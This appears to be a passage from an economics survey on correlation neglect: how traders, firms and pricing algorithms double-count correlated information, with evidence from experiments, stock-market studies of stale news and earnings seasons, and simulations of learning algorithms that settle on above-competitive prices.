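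Experiments on learning from other people have found both mistakes. The subjects in Bonn seem to have learned too little from prices, which may be why trading did not correct their double-counting.

### When the errors cancel

Whether a large market averages out double-counting depends on whether traders double-count the same source. Suppose thousands of traders each have four signals like those in the first example, but the error shared by one trader's signals is unrelated to the errors in anyone else's. The asset is worth 1, and the traders ignore what they could learn from the price. If they all account for the correlation, the price is 0.62, because each trader discounts her signals for noise. If they all neglect it, the price is 0.80, which is closer to the truth. The signal errors cancel across traders, so the overreaction only offsets some of that discount.

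If all traders see the same four signals, their errors don't cancel out, and the price contains the full error no matter how many traders there are. This happened in the Bonn markets, where everyone in a group gave too much weight to the same signal from computer A.

In *Aggregate Efficiency in Games*, Mudekereza (2025) asks how many of the possible ways signals can be related would cause any harm. In the model, many people choose between two actions, such as getting vaccinated or not, rather than trading assets. The benefit of a choice depends on how many others make it. Each person sees a sample of other people's choices and treats them as independent.

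Signals can be linked in pairs, threes and larger groups, so ten signals have 1,013 correlations. Mudekereza treats every pattern of correlations as equally likely and proves that, as samples grow, almost all patterns produce the same distribution of totals as independent signals. With 30 signals, the two distributions are within 0.01 of each other, on a distance scale from 0 to 1, for more than 98% of patterns. Positive links between some signals offset negative links between others, so people who assume independence are usually close to right about the total.

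The result depends on what counts as a typical pattern. Most patterns in this collection have no common cause, whereas signals in real markets are usually correlated because they share a source, which makes the correlations positive. A pattern picked this way also nearly always has the two actions about equally common, which isn't true of most products or investments. Mudekereza partly defends the choice, arguing that such patterns would arise if many independent sponsors paid for the information people see. Sponsors who coordinate would produce different patterns.

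In games where each person gains less from an action as more people take it, correlation neglect does no harm in large samples as long as the share of people in the sample who take the action approaches the true share. This can happen even when observations are strongly correlated. For example, a search engine may show people more of whatever they saw first, but a long enough search will still give them an accurate sample.

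It doesn't happen if every pair of signals has the same positive correlation, as with a story that everyone repeats. In one of Mudekereza's examples, 68% of people would take an action if they knew how many others were taking it. With perfectly correlated signals, only 50% do, however many signals they see. Each person sees only people who take the action or only people who don't, and treats this as overwhelming evidence.

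### When someone arranges the information

Harmful patterns are rare among all possible ones, but Mudekereza argues that some businesses have a reason to create them. One example is the seller of a luxury good whose buyers don't want to meet other owners. Suppose 20% of people own it and a shopper will meet three people. If those meetings are independent, the chance that none of the three is an owner is 0.8³, or 51%.

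Suppose the seller can cluster owners together, through clubs for instance, so that a fifth of shoppers see only owners and the rest see none. Shoppers who neglect the correlation conclude that either everyone owns the good or no one does. The first group puts the chance of meeting no owner at zero and the others put it at 100%, for an average of 80%. The good seems more exclusive than it is, so more people will buy it at a given price. Mudekereza shows that the seller's profit rises with the amount of clustering when shoppers see many people. The extra profit disappears in large samples if the clusters are loose enough that people eventually see a fair mix of owners and non-owners.

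This pattern can arise without anyone planning it. In Mudekereza's model of a labour market, workers and firms use what they learn from their contacts to decide whether to look for a match. If they hear about jobs through networks of similar people, their signals are positively correlated, and neglecting this can reduce both the number who look and the number who find work. A regulator could check for such patterns by sampling people's choices in many regions. If the totals vary much more across regions than they would if people chose independently, the signals probably share a source.

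### Traders who leave the learning to an algorithm

Software that simplifies data can also double-count. *Equilibrium Information Aggregation under Machine Learning* (Ellis, Piccione and Zhang, 2026) studies traders who use an algorithm to estimate how signals, prices and values are related, and then choose their positions with the formula above. The algorithm, published by Chow and Liu in 1968, describes the data as a tree. It links variables in pairs so that only one path joins any two of them, and ignores every other relation. It picks the tree that best fits past data, which for normally distributed data means keeping the strongest correlations that can form a tree.

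With one private signal, a price and a value, the tree keeps two of the three possible links. If it drops the link between the signal and the price, the trader treats the two as independent evidence about the value. But the price partly reflects trades based on that same signal, so she counts the signal once directly and again through the price. If the tree drops the link between the signal and the value instead, she relies on the price alone.

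If the price were very informative, the algorithm would link every signal to it and nobody would trade on signals any more, so the price would contain no information. Ellis and colleagues prove that the price therefore always contains less information than the traders have between them, by at least a fixed amount, even if random changes in the asset's supply are tiny.

Suppose five groups of traders each have one signal, and the value and the signals' errors have a variance of 1. Together, the five signals explain 83% of the variation in the value. If supply is almost constant, the price explains 69% when traders use the algorithm, and close to 83% when they follow Bayes' rule. In one such case, the paper's formulas imply that only about 0.4% of traders use their own signals. The gap between what the signals explain and what the price explains shrinks as the number of groups grows, but more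 slowly than with Bayesian traders.

Double-counting is easiest to see in a second version of the model, where everyone sees the same two signals, whose errors are correlated. The price then adds only noise from the asset's supply, so a Bayesian trader ignores it. A trader whose tree links both signals to the value double-counts their shared error, while one whose tree links only the price to the value interprets the price correctly. Ellis and colleagues note that using the noisier price correctly can be better than using the signals incorrectly. When the correlation and the supply noise are both small, some traders double-count and others rely on the price. If more traders traded on the signals, the price would become more informative, and the algorithm would switch some of them back to the price.

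The algorithm also limits how much traders can double-count. It links both signals to the value only if they are less correlated with each other than each is with the value. If the value and the errors have equal variances, the correlation between the errors must be below about 0.41, so a double-counter overstates the precision of the two signals by at most about 41%. With a stronger correlation, the tree leaves out at least one direct link, and the trader uses too little information instead of double-counting.

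The algorithm chooses a tree by how well it fits the data, regardless of profit. Two trees can fit equally well but earn different amounts, so a trader who loses money by double-counting will not necessarily switch to using the price.

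## Is there evidence of correlation neglect in real markets?

Share prices often react to old news as if it were partly new, then move back within days or weeks. Correlation neglect would explain this, but it is hard to rule out every other explanation using data from real markets. There is much less evidence on firms, and none of the studies described here measures what a firm believes about its rival's information.

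### Telling neglect apart from other mistakes

Enke and Zimmermann created their subjects' signals, so they knew how correlated the signals were. Researchers studying real markets see prices, trades and published stories, but they rarely know which stories each trader read or how much the errors in those stories overlapped. This makes correlation neglect hard to distinguish from other behavior. A trader who buys after a repeated story may be counting the same information twice, but she may also have missed the story the first time or overreact to all news.

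*Investor Inattention and the Market Impact of Summary Statistics* (Gilbert, Kogan and colleagues, 2012) uses the path of the price to distinguish between some of these mistakes. The idea is easiest to see in the earlier trading example, where the value and the signal's error both have a variance of 1, and the correct price after a signal of 1 is 0.50. Suppose a second report repeats the first exactly, half of the traders make a mistake, and nobody learns from the price.

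| What half of the traders do | Price after the first report | Price after the repeat | Average value of the asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make no mistake | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Miss the first report | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Think every report has half its true error variance | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Take the repeat for an independent report | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The price rises when the information is repeated and falls back later only if traders double-count it. In Gilbert and colleagues' model, attentive traders also foresee the second rise and buy early, so the price starts to climb before the repeat comes out.

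This pattern could come from one kind of forgetting rather than correlation neglect. A trader may raise her estimate after the first report, then forget the report but keep the higher estimate. The repeat looks new to her, so she counts the same information twice, although she would have understood the overlap if she had remembered the first report. If she had also forgotten her estimate, the repeat would only restore it, and the price wouldn't overshoot.

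Some trading on old news isn't a mistake. Peress and Schmidt (2023), in *Uncertainty about What's in the Price*, model traders who can't be sure whether the price already reflects their information and judge this from recent price movements. Some of them trade on stale news, and market makers allow for that, so after a price rise a purchase moves the price less than a sale does. Heavy trading after a repeated story is therefore weak evidence of correlation neglect, and a predictable price reversal is better evidence.

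### The EntreMed case

On a Sunday in May 1998, the New York Times ran a front-page article about two drugs that had shrunk tumours in mice. Shares in EntreMed, the small company behind the drugs, rose about 330%, from about $12 at Friday's close to $51.81 at Monday's close, after reaching $85 during the day. But Nature and several newspapers, including the Times, had reported the research more than five months earlier. The shares had risen 28% to $15.25 on the day of those reports.

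The EntreMed case is well known from a 2001 study by Huberman and Regev, but it is weak evidence of double-counting. If traders had only counted the same news twice, the share price should have fallen back to around $12, but it still closed above $30 in each of the next three weeks. A better explanation is that the Sunday article reached new people. EntreMed's finance chief said it had made more people aware of the research, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs*. People who first heard of the drugs that Sunday could not have double-counted the earlier news, though they may well have been too excited about a treatment tested only in mice. Other biotechnology shares rose too, which suggests general enthusiasm.

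### Stale stories about many companies

Tetlock (2011), in *All the News That's Fit to Reprint*, measured how stale each news story was by comparing its text with the previous ten stories about the same company. Share prices responded less to stale stories, so investors do discount repetition. But returns on the day of a stale story tended to reverse over the following week, which means investors discounted it too little. Individual investors traded more aggressively on news when it was stale, and the reversal was larger in the shares they traded more.

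The reversal is evidence against the idea that investors had simply missed the original story. Tetlock measured the overlap between texts, not what readers remembered, so the reversal doesn't show whether investors had forgotten the original story or had failed to see that the two stories shared a source.

Repeated economic news seems to have a similar effect on the whole market. Birz (2017), in *Stale Economic News, Media and the Stock Market*, classified newspaper and newswire headlines about unemployment figures that the government had already released. The tone of these headlines predicted the S&P 500's return over the next week, and the effect reversed completely in the week after. Major economic releases are easy to follow, so probably few professional investors first learned the figures from a newspaper.

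### An index made of published numbers

Gilbert and colleagues found a case in which the researcher knows exactly which information is being repeated. The Conference Board's monthly Leading Economic Index is a weighted average of ten indicators, such as building permits and new claims for unemployment benefit. Seven of them are public at least 24 hours before the index comes out, and the Conference Board estimates the other three from past data. The formula is public, so anyone can work out the index in advance.

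The index should therefore not move prices. Yet between 1997 and 2009, S&P 500 futures rose the day before a good reading, rose again when the index came out, and lost the gain over the following day. Bad readings produced the opposite pattern. A trader who bought before good readings, sold after them and did the reverse for bad ones would have made 0.65% per release before costs, or almost 8% a year. After the release, trading volume rose by 7% and volatility by 26%.

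The effect was strongest in the shares for which investors' beliefs about the whole economy matter most. The same strategy earned 1.50% per release in the fifth of S&P 500 shares that move most with the market, and 0.32% in the fifth that move least. The S&P 500 is one of the index's ten indicators, so a trader who reacts to the index is partly reacting to last month's share prices.

This is good evidence that some investors treat a summary as new information, but it doesn't show why. They may not know how the Conference Board builds the index, or they may know but not think of it when the number is released. Both resemble the failure Enke and Zimmermann found in Bonn, where many subjects double-counted until a hint drew their attention to how the messages were made. A trader may also buy because she expects others to, as Gilbert and colleagues' attentive investors do, but that only works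 if someone else is making the mistake.

### Reprints and recombinations

In *When Can the Market Identify Old News?*, Fedyk and Hodson (2019) tested whether a story that combines two earlier ones fools investors more often than a straight copy. They ran the test on finance professionals and then on share prices. Combined stories should fool investors more often if they struggle to see how sources overlap, but how a story repeats old news shouldn't matter much if they merely forget it.

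In an online test, 41 professionals from banks, hedge funds and similar institutions each rated how new 40 headlines were on a scale from 1 to 7, with ten seconds per headline. Twenty of the headlines were about an invented company. Some headlines were reprints, which repeated a single earlier headline, and others were recombinations, which merged two, such as one about good quarterly earnings and one about a failing design business. Both kinds shared 81.1% of their words with earlier headlines, on average. New headlines scored 4.52, recombinations 3.03 and reprints 2.61. Of the 36 people who finished, 72% rated recombinations as newer than reprints and 19% did the opposite.

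Memory could still explain part of the gap. A reader has to remember two earlier headlines to recognise that a recombination is entirely old, but only one to recognise a reprint. If she remembers each headline independently with a probability of 0.8, she will recognise 80% of reprints but only 64% of recombinations, even if she fully understands how they overlap. Fedyk and Hodson didn't test what participants remembered, so a test that left the earlier headlines on the screen would give clearer evidence.

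The market test used 17 million articles from the Bloomberg terminal between 2000 and 2014. It classified an article as old if at least 60% of its distinct words had appeared in the five most similar articles about the same company over the previous three days. An old article counted as a reprint if a single earlier article contained at least 80% of its repeated words, and otherwise as a recombination. About 70% of articles were old, and about a quarter of those were recombinations.

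When more of a company's news was old, its share price moved less on the next trading day. But when another 10% of the company's articles were recombinations instead of reprints, the price moved 0.13 percentage points more, up or down. Other reasonable definitions of old news gave figures between 0.06 and 0.21 points. The larger moves were also more likely to reverse over the following days, which is evidence against the view that recombinations help investors by connecting facts they hadn't put together.

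The comparison window is only three days, so investors are less likely to have forgotten the original stories, although a busy trader may never have read them. A recombination requires at least two recent stories about a company, so recombinations may also appear at more eventful times. Fedyk and Hodson control for the number of stories, recent price moves and volatility, but the articles were not randomly assigned to companies.

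Experience has helped investors only in part. Between 2001 and 2014 they reacted less and less to old news, but their extra reaction to recombinations grew from about zero to 0.18 points. In the journal version, Fedyk and Hodson (2023) report that the effect holds for news of different tone and ambiguity, and at different levels of investor attention. Among studies of news, this comes closest to showing neglect of a common source, because the share of repeated news stays the same and only the difficulty of seeing the overlap changes.

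### Earnings seasons

Guo and Wachter (2025), in *Correlation neglect in asset prices*, look for correlation neglect in the American stock market over almost a century. Most American companies end their financial quarters in December, March, June and September. About 45% of them announce their results in the following month and 48% in the month after that. Different companies report in January and February, but they all describe the same three months. If that quarter was a lucky one, all these reports overstate how well companies will do in the long run, and for the same reason.

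An investor who neglects the correlation between the January and February reports will treat the February reports as fresh evidence. In Guo and Wachter's model, the market is worth 1 if the economy is productive and 0 if it isn't. Suppose investors first value it at 0.50. After good news in January, they should raise their valuation to 0.625 and keep it there. If the same news reappears in February and they mistake it for new information, they raise their valuation to 0.70. The next quarter's news brings the price back to 0.625 on average.

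When the market's return in the first month of a quarter was one percentage point higher, the next month's return was 0.28 points higher on average. When the second month's return was one point higher, the return in the first month of the next quarter was 0.28 points lower on average. The difference between the two effects is more than four times its standard error, and the pattern holds in both halves of the sample. Forecasts based on this pattern that used only past data explained 4.2% of the variation in monthly returns, while none of the other predictors that Guo and Wachter tried explained more than 0.6%.

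Several details tie the pattern to earnings reports:

- The reversal is weak in the first week of a new quarter, when almost no company has reported yet.
- The whole pattern is stronger when the earnings in the second month resemble those in the first.
- It also appears in the returns of separate industries, relative to the market. It is larger in industries with more companies and with more closely related earnings, and much weaker in artificial "industries" of randomly chosen companies.

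Changes in risk are an unlikely explanation, because the forecasts imply that shares should do worse than Treasury bills in 24% of months. For risk to explain this, investors would have to think shares were safer than Treasury bills in those months.

Analysts' forecasts of long-run earnings growth give more direct but less clear evidence of beliefs. Revisions in the second month tended to continue those in the first, but revisions in the next quarter were almost unrelated to those of the second month. A reversal appears only after adjusting for how slowly analysts usually change their forecasts.

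It is also uncertain how much of the rise in the second month comes from double-counting. In the model, investors react correctly to the first reports. In an interview for Knowledge at Wharton's *What if investors aren't processing information as efficiently as we've assumed?*, Wachter instead described investors who react too little at first and too much afterwards. If they react too little in January, prices will keep rising in February even if nobody double-counts, and only the later reversal requires an overreaction. The finding about similar earnings also has a rival explanation. Kahneman and Tversky argued in 1973 that consistent evidence makes people more confident, which would produce the same result even if investors never think about where the reports come from.

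Still, forgetting seems a less plausible explanation here than in the news studies. Investors follow earnings season closely, and it is much easier to remember that January's results were good than to work out how much of February's results reflects the same good quarter.

### Markets also react too little

Correlation neglect makes people overreact to repeated news, but investors seem to underreact to much of what they read. Didisheim, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *The Inefficient Pricing of News*, used a language model to turn 6.7 million Reuters articles from 1996 to 2022 into numbers that represent their meaning. They removed whatever they could predict from known facts about each company, such as its size and past returns. What remained predicted share returns for up to 18 months. In a portfolio built on these predictions, 62.1% of the weight was on topics where the price kept drifting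 in its initial direction, a sign of underreaction.

The predictable part of the news, by contrast, barely predicted returns. Investors therefore seem fairly good at ignoring text that only restates a company's known characteristics. This is some evidence against widespread double-counting, but the method would miss most of the short reversals that Tetlock found, because Didisheim and colleagues removed near-duplicate articles and used each month's news only at the end of the month.

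They also found overreaction to ambiguous stories and to those that attract a lot of attention, including reports of sharp price swings during the day. A trader who reacts to a story about a price rise may be counting the news behind the rise a second time, as in Bastianello and Fontanier's model, but a striking headline might cause overreaction on its own.

Other work suggests that news spreads slowly through the market. Tao, Brooks and Bell (2020), in *Tomorrow's Fish and Chip Paper?*, sorted American shares by whether prices had absorbed their news quickly or slowly, and found a difference in returns of 1.39 percentage points a month. Research described on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2019) found that underreaction to news weakened for several years after the financial crisis and grew again between 2015 and 2018. Since investors can react too little to a first report and too much to its repeats,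 a researcher who looks only at the total response may find no error.

### What firms learn about demand and rivals

Investors' mistakes show up in public price data, but firms' beliefs are harder to observe. *Firms' Beliefs and Learning* (Aguirregabiria and Jeon, 2018) reviews models in which firms can be wrong about demand or about each other, and the methods economists use to infer these beliefs from firms' behavior.

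Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes (2018) followed a new British market in which power stations sell the grid a service that keeps the electricity system's frequency stable. The firms began with little idea of demand or of how rivals would bid. Until prices settled, models in which firms learn from past behaviour predicted their bids better than a model of fully informed competition. Over about six years, prices settled at a level consistent with each firm responding correctly to the others. This shows that firms can learn a lot about rivals, but a settled market may still contain the correlation neglect in He and Libgober's duopoly, where it changes the average price by less than 1% in the main example.

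Firms also differ in how well they anticipate competitors. Goldfarb and Xiao (2011) studied which local telephone markets new companies entered after deregulation in the United States, and found that more experienced and better-educated managers tended to choose markets with fewer competitors. This doesn't establish correlation neglect, because a manager can misjudge how many rivals will enter without having any view on how closely the rivals' information matches his own.

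Goldfarb and Xiao studied bar owners who read too much into the effect of unusual weather on their sales. This resembles neglect of correlation among one's own signals. If a wet season gives the errors in eight weeks of sales a pairwise correlation of 0.5, those weeks contain as much information about lasting demand as about 1.8 independent weeks. An owner who treats all eight as independent may close a bar that would have recovered. But an owner who never thinks about the weather might do the same, so this behaviour alone can't show which mistake he is making. Neither mistake involves what rival bars know.

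Researchers also can't infer firms' beliefs about correlation from their output alone. In He and Libgober's main example, two firms that completely neglect the correlation and learn the price sensitivity choose an aggression of 0.2160. Two firms that are right about the correlation but think the price sensitivity is 1.02, when it is really 1, choose exactly the same aggression.

### What a test on firms would need

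He and Libgober show theoretically that a firm that neglects correlation overestimates price sensitivity. To test this, a researcher would need both firms' demand forecasts, recorded before they choose their output. The correlation between the forecast errors would show how correlated the firms' information is. If the variances are 1 and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, about a month of paired daily forecasts would be enough to reject a firm's belief that the errors are independent, by the usual standard of two standard errors.

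The researcher would also have to ask each firm what it thinks its rival forecast, and how far it thinks the price would fall if output rose by one unit. Researchers have long surveyed firms about how uncertain they are about their own demand, as in Guiso and Parigi's (1999) work on investment, so adding questions about rivals would be a small change.

Measuring the true price sensitivity is harder. By the earlier calculation, one firm would need about 55,000 days of small random changes in output, or a year of data from about 150 similar markets. If machine breakdowns moved output as much as the firms' signals normally do, about 19 markets observed for a year would be enough. A good measure of each day's demand would reduce both numbers.

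With these data, the researcher could look for the 17% overestimate that the theory predicts in the example with a correlation of 0.5. But overconfidence can produce nearly the same result. A firm that is right about the correlation but underestimates the error variance of the signals by 10% will expect too high a price on good days and overestimate price sensitivity by about 14%. The researcher therefore has to check how well each firm judges the accuracy of its own forecasts.

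An experiment would avoid some of these problems. A trade association could tell a random half of its members how closely their past forecasts had matched their rivals'. The figures would have to be old and anonymous, because competition authorities may object if rivals exchange current forecasts. Firms that had neglected the correlation should then lower their estimates of price sensitivity when they next review their records. Those estimates would be better to measure than output, which would change much less.

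Electricity markets have detailed records of output and breakdowns that could be used to test for correlation neglect, but generators that can see their rivals' daily output are unlikely to keep making the mistake. A better setting would be an industry in which a regulator or tax authority collects each firm's daily output but doesn't publish it.

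## Can pricing algorithms make a similar mistake?

Sellers that let software test prices can end up charging more than the competitive price, because each program estimates its own demand without accounting for the rival's price. If the two programs tend to test high prices at the same time, a seller seems to lose few customers when it raises its price. He and Libgober cite such experiments as one source of correlation neglect among firms, which here means ignoring the correlation between a seller's test prices and its rival's.

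### Two sellers who test prices together

He and Libgober's example comes from Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, whose numbers make the mechanism easy to follow. Two sellers have no costs, and seller 1's sales are

$$q_1 = 0.48 - 0.9\,p_1 + 0.6\,p_2 + \text{noise}$$

Seller 2's sales follow the same formula with the prices swapped. If both sellers knew demand and each set the best price given the other's, both would charge 0.40, the competitive price. A monopolist who owned both products would charge 0.80.

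Suppose seller 1 doesn't know this formula and fits a straight line to its own prices and sales. The slope of the best-fitting line is the covariance of sales and price divided by the variance of price. Writing $b$ for 0.9 and $c$ for 0.6, and assuming that the noise is unrelated to prices, the slope is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(q_1,p_1)}{\mathrm{Var}(p_1)} = -b + c\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p_1,p_2)}{\mathrm{Var}(p_1)}$$

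The last term is an omitted-variable bias, the error that arises when a regression omits a variable that affects the outcome and is correlated with one it includes. If both sellers vary their prices equally, the bias is $c$ times the correlation $\rho$ between their test prices, and the seller estimates that a one-unit price rise reduces its sales by $b - c\rho$ units instead of $b$.

Suppose each seller tests prices of 0.35 and 0.45 equally often, and their choices match three times out of four, which is a correlation of 0.5. When seller 1 raises its price from 0.35 to 0.45, the increase alone reduces its sales by 0.09 units. But its rival's price is also 0.05 higher on average, which raises seller 1's sales by 0.03. Seller 1 therefore sees its sales fall by only 0.06, and estimates that they fall by 0.6 units per unit of price instead of 0.9. On that estimate its best price is 0.50, although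 the best reply to a rival charging 0.40 is 0.40.

Seller 2 makes the same mistake, so both move to 0.50. If they run new tests around that price, they go to 0.525 next, and they settle at about 0.533. The general formula comes from the fact that, on a straight demand line, the best price is the one at which sales equal the estimated response times the price. Both sellers are there when $a-(b-c)p = (b-c\rho)p$, where $a$ is 0.48, so

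$$p = \frac{a}{2b - c\,(1+\rho)}$$

| Correlation of test prices | Estimated sales lost per unit of price | Price where both settle | Profit of each seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.144 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.157 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.171 |
| 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.184 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.192 |

In the paper's online appendix (2020), Hansen and colleagues derive the results at the two ends of this table. With uncorrelated tests, leaving out the rival's price does no harm. With perfectly correlated tests, each seller measures the effect of both prices rising together, which is what a monopolist would want to know.

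### The same direction as in the duopoly

A seller that estimates a response of 0.6 thinks it must cut its price by 1.67 to sell one more unit, when a cut of 1.11 would be enough. This corresponds to a high $r$ in He and Libgober's duopoly, where a firm that neglects correlation and has to learn $r$ also overestimates it. Competition softens in both cases. Average output stays the same in the duopoly, but here the average price rises, by a third when the correlation is 0.5.

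When Hansen and colleagues write that sellers "overestimate own price sensitivity", they mean that the estimated slope, with its minus sign, is too high, as −0.6 is higher than −0.9. Their appendix makes clear that the estimate is too low in absolute value, so sellers underestimate how strongly demand responds to their own prices.

The result depends on what the sellers have to learn, as in the duopoly. Hansen and colleagues describe a 2015 paper by Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt in which two sellers repeatedly fit lines that omit the rival's price. If the sellers know how buyers respond to their own price and learn only the line's intercept, they reach the competitive price. If they know the intercept and learn the response, they reach the monopoly price. If they learn both, the outcome depends on where they start.

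### How independent programs fall into step

So far the correlation has been an assumption. Hansen and colleagues asked whether it would arise on its own between two programs that never exchange information.

They used an algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard method for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. For each possible price, the program keeps the average profit so far and adds a bonus that is larger for prices it has rarely tried. In its basic form, the score after $t$ periods for a price it has tried $n$ times is

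$$\text{average profit} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}$$

The program posts the price with the highest score. A monopolist using this method will eventually find the best price without knowing the shape of the demand curve.

Hansen and colleagues had two sellers run a refined version of UCB, choosing among 91 prices from 0.10 to 1.00 for two million periods. Neither program used the other's price. The researchers varied the signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how much a single test reveals. At a ratio of 10, random shocks change profit by up to 0.1 in either direction. At a ratio of 0.1, they change it by up to 10, about 70 times the competitive profit.

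| Signal-to-noise ratio | Median price with two sellers | Runs in which the two prices ended within one cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3% |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 4% |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 7% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 25% |
| 2.5 | 0.70 | 54% |
| 5 | 0.74 | 64% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 69% |

Noisy tests lead to prices near the competitive 0.40, and clear tests lead to prices near the monopoly's 0.80.

A case with only two prices, 0.40 and 0.80, and no noise shows why. Each seller earns 0.144 if both charge 0.40 and 0.192 if both charge 0.80. If only one charges 0.40, it earns 0.24 and the other earns nothing, so a seller earns more by charging 0.40 whatever its rival charges.

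Each program starts by trying both prices once. Suppose seller 1 starts high and seller 2 low, and then they swap. Each has now earned nothing at 0.80 and 0.24 at 0.40. Their records are identical, so they post the same price from the third period on. The high price then always earns 0.192 and the low price 0.144, so both programs settle on the high price and test the low one less and less often. Neither undercuts the other after the first two periods, and those periods count for less and less in the averages. Hansen and colleagues prove this result for two prices without noise.

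Noise breaks the pattern by giving the two programs different records. They then test different prices at different times, and each learns that undercutting is profitable.

### Prices that jump and fall back

Prices can also be correlated only some of the time. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (Cho and Williams, 2024) models two sellers who care only about current profit, don't communicate and can't carry out threats. Each seller weighs two descriptions of its rival, one in which the rival's price doesn't depend on the seller's and one in which it changes by $m$ for each unit change in the seller's price. The seller estimates $m$ from past prices. Under the second description, the seller's best price is the competitive formula with $b - cm$ in place of $b$, which is the same distortion as the omitted-variable bias.

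Most of the time both sellers charge about the competitive price, with small independent random changes. Occasionally these changes happen to line up for a while. Each seller's estimate of $m$ rises, so both raise their prices, and each treats the joint rise as more evidence that its rival follows its price changes. Prices climb quickly to near the monopoly level. They then stop rising together, the correlation disappears from the recent data, and the independent random changes bring prices back to the competitive level.

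The path resembles a cartel that forms and then collapses into a price war, but it involves no agreement or punishment. The episodes don't occur if both sellers stick to the first description, and they become rarer as the number of sellers grows. Cho and Williams also prove that the competitive price is the only stable resting point, so a study only of where prices settle would miss these episodes.

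### Which rivals a seller can see

Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, work out where prices settle when sellers see only some of their rivals' prices. Each seller tests prices slightly above and below its usual one, estimates its sales as a linear function of its own price and the rival prices it can see, and moves its usual price partway to the best price under that estimate.

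Under certain conditions on demand, each seller ends up acting as if rivals would raise their prices by $A$ whenever it raised its own by one. Economists call such a guess a conjectural variation. Critics have long asked where these guesses come from, and Light and Wang derive them from the test prices. For a seller who sees no rival prices, $A$ is the covariance of its test prices with the rival's, divided by the variance of its own. With two test prices, $A$ is the chance that the rival posts its high price when the seller does, minus the chance that the rival does so when the seller posts its low price. In the earlier example, $A$ is 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.5.

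Sellers' price tests can overlap without coordination. Limits on how often a marketplace accepts price changes lead many programs to update at the same times, and sellers often use the same repricing software. Suppose a shared tool makes each seller post its high test price 75% of the time in the same half of all periods and 25% of the time in the rest. Then $A$ is 0.25, and the sellers in the example settle at a price of 0.46, about 14% above the competitive price.

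If every seller sees every rival's price, the bias disappears and prices go to the competitive level, even if the tests are correlated. Seeing only some rivals can push prices below that level. In one of Light and Wang's examples, three small sellers watch a large one but not each other. The small sellers' tests have a correlation of 0.1 with each other and about 0.45 with the large seller's. The shared link to the large seller would by itself give the small sellers' tests a correlation of 0.2 (0.45 squared). The actual correlation is only 0.1, so once the regression allows for the large seller's price, the small sellers' tests seem to move in opposite directions. Each small seller gets an $A$ of −1/8 for the others, overestimates how many sales it would lose by raising its price, and charges too little.

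Seeing a rival's price can also lower a seller's revenue. Suppose each seller's sales are $100 - 10p$ plus $c$ times the rival's price, where $p$ is the seller's own price. Seller 2 sees seller 1's price, and seller 1 may or may not see seller 2's.

| Effect of rival's price ($c$) | Seller 1's $A$ if it can't see the rival | Revenue if it can't see | Revenue if it can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.4 | 882 | 826 |
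| 4 | 0.5 | 389 | 391 |

Seller 2 raises its price by $c/20$ for each unit that seller 1 adds, which is 0.45 in the first row and 0.20 in the second. Seller 1 would earn the most by taking this response into account. In the first row, its biased estimate of the response happens to be almost right, so it benefits from acting like a price leader. In the second, it greatly overestimates the response and sets its price too high. Seller 2 earns more in both rows when seller 1 is blind (about 1,057 instead of 826 in the first), because seller 1 then charges more.

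### How software differs from a person who neglects correlation

A person who neglects correlation has a wrong belief about the rival's information, while a program that omits the rival's price has no estimate of the rival. But the program's results are the same as if it assumed the two prices were unrelated, because only then would the omission be harmless. A hint like the one that helped Enke and Zimmermann's subjects can't change a regression, though an engineer can add the missing variable if the seller has the data.

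In He and Libgober's duopoly, the firms' errors are correlated whatever the firms do, whereas pricing programs can create the correlation through their own choices, as the UCB programs do. More accurate signals therefore shrink the duopolist's mistake, but clearer tests make it easier for two programs' choices to become correlated.

Sellers may also prefer not to fix the program. Hansen and colleagues point out that competitors may jointly have an incentive to be "willfully misspecified". In Berman and Heller's model, firms keep analysts who underestimate price elasticity because the resulting prices are more profitable.

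### What simulations can tell us about real sellers

Simulations can show that independent programs are able to reach monopoly prices, and under which conditions, but not how often this happens, because the result depends on the algorithm, the noise and the timing. In one variant in Hansen and colleagues' appendix, the noise grew over time, and the median price stayed at about 0.5 even when tests were clearest. The simulations also assume stable demand and sellers who change prices at the same time. If a period lasts 15 minutes, one of the lengths Hansen and colleagues suggest, two million periods take 57 years.

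Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) found the effect over much shorter periods. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, they simulated landlords with demand estimates from the Greater Boston rental market and found rents above the competitive level. The simulation is evidence of what the pricing rule would do in a realistic market, but it doesn't show that landlords use the rule.

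The closest thing to field evidence is Hansen and colleagues' analysis of 830 Amazon products from 2014 and 2015. For many products, the top two sellers' prices were almost unrelated, while for many others they moved almost perfectly together. Products with steadier demand, judged by how regularly new reviews arrived, had more closely correlated prices and higher prices relative to other sellers. Both patterns fit the theory, but shared costs could also make prices move together, and the study observed neither costs nor the sellers' algorithms. Prices could also be correlated because sellers use the same AI model, a separate cause that *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) contrasts with independent learning.

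### Possible remedies

Independent random price tests work well if sellers keep running them. Hansen and colleagues replaced UCB with a program that picks a random price 1% of the time and otherwise uses the price with the best average profit. The median price then stayed at 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level. A seller can also use such tests to check its own estimate. In the first example, if sales vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 0.05, about 60 independent tests of 0.35 and 0.45 would be enough to tell a response of 0.9 from one of 0.6 (two standard errors).

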